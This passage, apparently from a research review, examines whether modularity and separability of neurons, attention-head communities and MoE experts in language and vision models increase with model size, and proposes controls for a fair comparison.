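An exponent of 0.6 corresponds to a β of about 1.67. Isolating twice as many features takes a little over three times as many neurons, because features that were already isolated become cleaner too. For example, the score of a feature at a tenth of the original cutoff rank rises from about 45 to about 146 when the cutoff doubles.

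In the model, neurons that isolate a feature better are easier to match across networks. If a feature has the same score s in two networks and the rest of each neuron's activity is unrelated, the correlation between the neurons is s/(1 + s). A score of 1 gives a correlation of 0.5, and a score of 9 gives 0.9. Mixed neurons are hard to match because each network can mix its less important features differently.

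The slow growth is weak support for this model because some value of β above 1 fits any exponent below 1, and Dravid and colleagues have no independent measurement of β. They reproduced the predicted exponents in simulations, but they built the simulated activity from the model's own isolation scores. A better test is the model's further prediction that Rosetta neurons become more selective as networks grow while the remaining neurons become more mixed. The model makes no prediction about groups because it treats features one at a time, without accounting for which ones a network uses together.

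### The growing gap in selectivity

To test the prediction in language models, Dravid and colleagues measured the similarity between each neuron's output weights and the direction that raises the probability of each token in the vocabulary. They then calculated the excess kurtosis of each neuron's similarities, which is 0 for a normal distribution and high if a few tokens stand out from the rest. In Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5, the average excess kurtosis rose with model size for Rosetta neurons but stayed near 0 for other neurons. In vision models, they asked GPT-5.4 to judge whether the images that activated a neuron had one feature in common, and found a similar divergence between the two groups.

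Some of the increase in Rosetta neurons' average selectivity may come from a change in the sample. Rosetta neurons make up a smaller share of larger models, and the top 1% of neurons will have a higher average than the top 5% even if no neuron has become more selective. Comparing the same share of best-matched neurons at every size would control for this. But the changing sample can't explain everything, because the average for the other neurons in Pythia fell with size. If the only change were that fewer selective neurons counted as Rosetta neurons, that average should have risen slightly.

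Dravid and colleagues also looked at the 20 passages that activated each Rosetta neuron most strongly. In larger Pythia models, code and mathematics made up more of these passages relative to their share of the corpus, while general prose and conversation made up less. All the Pythia models trained on the same mixture and amount of text, so the larger ones had not seen more code. Random samples of other neurons showed no comparable shift. The results for Qwen2.5 were similar.

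This is the clearest sign that size makes some neurons more specific to a domain, but the categories are crude. All the mathematical text came from one dataset, so the neurons could be responding to that dataset's format. The passages that activate a neuron most strongly also show only what it does when it is most active. Lasy and colleagues found that some experts in MoE models look narrow by this standard but process a much wider range of text.

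Individual Rosetta neurons can be highly selective. Dravid and colleagues used the activity of one such neuron in Pythia-6.9B, which responded to JavaScript, to pick out JavaScript functions from a collection in six programming languages, with an F1 score of 0.98. A neuron in the same layer that also seemed to respond to JavaScript, but had no counterpart in the other model, scored 0.09, and picking functions at random scored 0.06. The first neuron therefore detects JavaScript very well, but this doesn't show that Pythia needs it to write JavaScript, or that Pythia could write JavaScript without the neurons for other languages.

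In these results, larger models have more neurons with a clear role, but those neurons make up a smaller share of the model. If someone dividing a model could confidently assign only these neurons to groups, the share left unassigned would grow with model size. However, Dravid and colleagues point out that circuits, attention heads and subspaces may carry shared computations that their method can't find, so the remaining neurons could still form separable groups.

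### Comparing groups across sizes

Some of the studies in earlier sections tested groups in two or more models from one family, which gives a more direct comparison.

| Study | Family and sizes | Measurement | Result, from smallest to largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | GPT-2 small, medium, large | Share of heads in the copying community | 21%, 12%, 26% |
| Wang | Pythia 160M, 2.8B | Share of heads in the copying community | 17%, 43% |
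| Wang | GPT-2 small, medium, large | Copying lost without the five strongest induction heads | 61%, 5%, 4% |
| Wang | Pythia 160M, 2.8B | Copying lost without the five strongest induction heads | 60%, 41% |
| Deng and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, 9B | Success at steering both concept and relation | 90%, 92% |
| Saha and colleagues | Pythia 160M, 410M | Syntax score with an orthogonal map | 0.95, 0.85 |
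| Saha and colleagues | Pythia 160M, 410M | Meaning score with an orthogonal map | 0.56, 0.67 |

Separability does not consistently increase with model size. The steering results barely change, and the scores for syntax and meaning, which come from retrieval rather than ablation, change in opposite directions.

Wang's copying communities make up a larger share of the largest model in each family, which would make them less useful as parts. However, the larger share could be a side effect of maximizing modularity (Q), which can miss small groups in large graphs.

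The five strongest induction heads matter less in the larger models, but they also make up a smaller share of all heads, 3.5% in GPT-2 small and 0.7% in GPT-2 large.

Han and colleagues' results for large models don't show a clear trend with size either. Measured by neuron overlap, domains were about equally distinct in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but the models come from different families, so other differences between them could hide an effect of size.

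Pochinkov and Schoots's selective pruning would be well suited to this question. Researchers could prune each model in a family until a skill such as coding fell to the same level in all of them, then compare the damage to other skills. Less damage in larger models would be direct evidence that their skills are more separable.

In *Neuron-Based Multifractal Analysis of Neuron Interaction Dynamics in Large Models*, Xiao, Ping and colleagues (2024) covered a wider range of sizes, using Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, but they measured the structure of the weights and not the effects of removing parts of the model. For each model, they built ten small networks by sampling 64 neurons per layer, and treated stronger weights as shorter distances. They counted how many neurons lay within a distance r of each neuron. If this number grows as r^D, the exponent D describes how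 quickly it grows with distance.

A network can have many such exponents, and Xiao and colleagues summarized their distribution with two numbers. The width w measures how varied the patterns of connection are, and α₀ measures how irregular the most common pattern is. They combined the two into a "degree of emergence" at training step t:

E = w(t)/w(0) × log(α₀(0)/α₀(t))

The score rises when connections become more varied and more regular than before training. Early in training, the score was low at every size, but by step 53,000 it was higher in larger models, growing roughly with the logarithm of model size. The comparison excluded the 14M and 31M models because they did not show the same move towards regularity. In the 14M model, α₀ rose during training instead of falling.

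By this measure, training reorganizes larger models more. But the method doesn't assign neurons to groups, and a network can have varied patterns of connection without having modules. The graph also omits links through the residual stream to more distant layers, and its distances depend on the partly arbitrary scale of the weights. A sample of 64 neurons covers a much larger share of a layer in the 14M model than in the 2.8B model, which makes the samples harder to compare.

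### More experts, or finer ones

MoE models can also grow by adding experts, or stay the same size and divide their neurons into smaller experts. If a layer has 16 experts and each token uses two, the router can choose from 120 combinations. Splitting every expert into four and using eight of the resulting 64 keeps the number of active neurons the same but raises the number of combinations to about 4.4 billion. Each expert can then become narrower, but the router can also spread a domain across many experts that also handle other domains, so separability could increase or decrease.

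Comparisons between released models don't settle the matter, although they suggest that the number of experts is not decisive:

- The most-used experts overlapped about equally between subjects in models with 64 and 128 routed experts per layer, although Wang, Xu and colleagues recorded routing only at the last token.
- An expert's most predictive features covered about as many topic clusters in gpt-oss-20b, with 32 experts per layer, as in OLMoE, with 64.
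- Moonlight's routing depends much more on the domain than DeepSeek-V2-Lite's, despite the same arrangement of experts, so other differences between models can have a large effect.
- DeepSeek-V3 coped much better with losing three-quarters of its experts than the standard MoE model in the EMO study, which has half as many per layer. More experts may have helped DeepSeek-V3, but it is also nearly 50 times larger.

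Expert boundaries also don't capture all of a model's sparsity. Szatkowski and colleagues measured critical sparsity inside the experts of Qwen3-30B-A3B and found levels at least comparable to those in dense models, with some experts much sparser than their layer's average. The router selects eight of the 128 experts for each token, which is 6.25% of the expert neurons. If half of those could be skipped, a token would need only about 3%. Smaller experts would help the router skip these neurons only if neurons that are inactive together were in the same expert.

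A direct test would train models on the same data with the same total and active numbers of neurons, varying only how finely the layers are divided into experts. It would then keep the same share of neurons for each domain and measure accuracy. Choosing among 256 small experts allows more flexibility than choosing among eight large ones, so even a poor partition may look better when its pieces are small. Each model would therefore need its own comparison with randomly chosen experts, and the selected experts would need testing on text not used to select them.

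### What a clean comparison would hold fixed

Han and colleagues' comparison with GPT-2 small can't isolate the effect of size, because GPT-2 also differs from the larger models in ability, training data and architecture. If a model can't do most physics tasks, a search for physical-reasoning neurons may find little more than neurons that respond to the words in those tasks. A much larger GPT-2 might still lack the newer models' domain-specific neurons, and a small model with modern training might have some of them.

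As models get larger, sparsity increases in T5 and several gated families, Rosetta neurons become more numerous and selective and shift towards code and mathematics, and Xiao and colleagues' score rises. These results suggest that modularity grows with size. However, the share of Rosetta neurons falls, which suggests that modularity erodes, as do the larger copying communities if the algorithm isn't responsible for them. Luo and colleagues' sparsity limits and the Gemma 2 steering results change little. None of the measurements that suggest growth involves removing a group or running it alone, so they don't show that larger models are more separable.

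A clean test would use one model family with the same data, tokenizer, activation function and proportions at every size. Pythia models of all sizes were trained on the same data for the same number of tokens, but that doesn't put them at the same stage of training. Luo and colleagues found that sparsity takes longer to settle in larger models and continues to change after the training loss has nearly levelled off. The test should therefore compare several checkpoints of each model. It should also use tasks that every size can do about equally well, with the same text and answer format for each.

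The overlap between tasks also depends on how many neurons are picked for each. If one picks 1,000 neurons for each of two tasks from GPT-2 small's 36,864, the two groups will share about 27 by chance, a Jaccard overlap of 1.4%. In a model with 2 million neurons, the overlap expected by chance is only 0.025%. Tasks would therefore appear more separate in larger models even if the neurons were chosen at random. Picking the same share of neurons at every size keeps chance overlap roughly constant, but it leaves very few neurons per task in small models. For ablations, it would be fairer to remove enough neurons to cause the same loss on the target task at every size, then compare the losses on other tasks with those from removing random neurons.

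Ability could still explain a difference between sizes, because a larger model usually predicts text better after the same amount of training. One check is to compare a fully trained small model with an earlier checkpoint of a larger one that has the same loss and similar task scores. If the two were equally separable, and the larger model then became more separable with further training, ability or training would explain the difference better than size. If the larger model were already more separable at the same loss, that would be good evidence that size itself has an effect.
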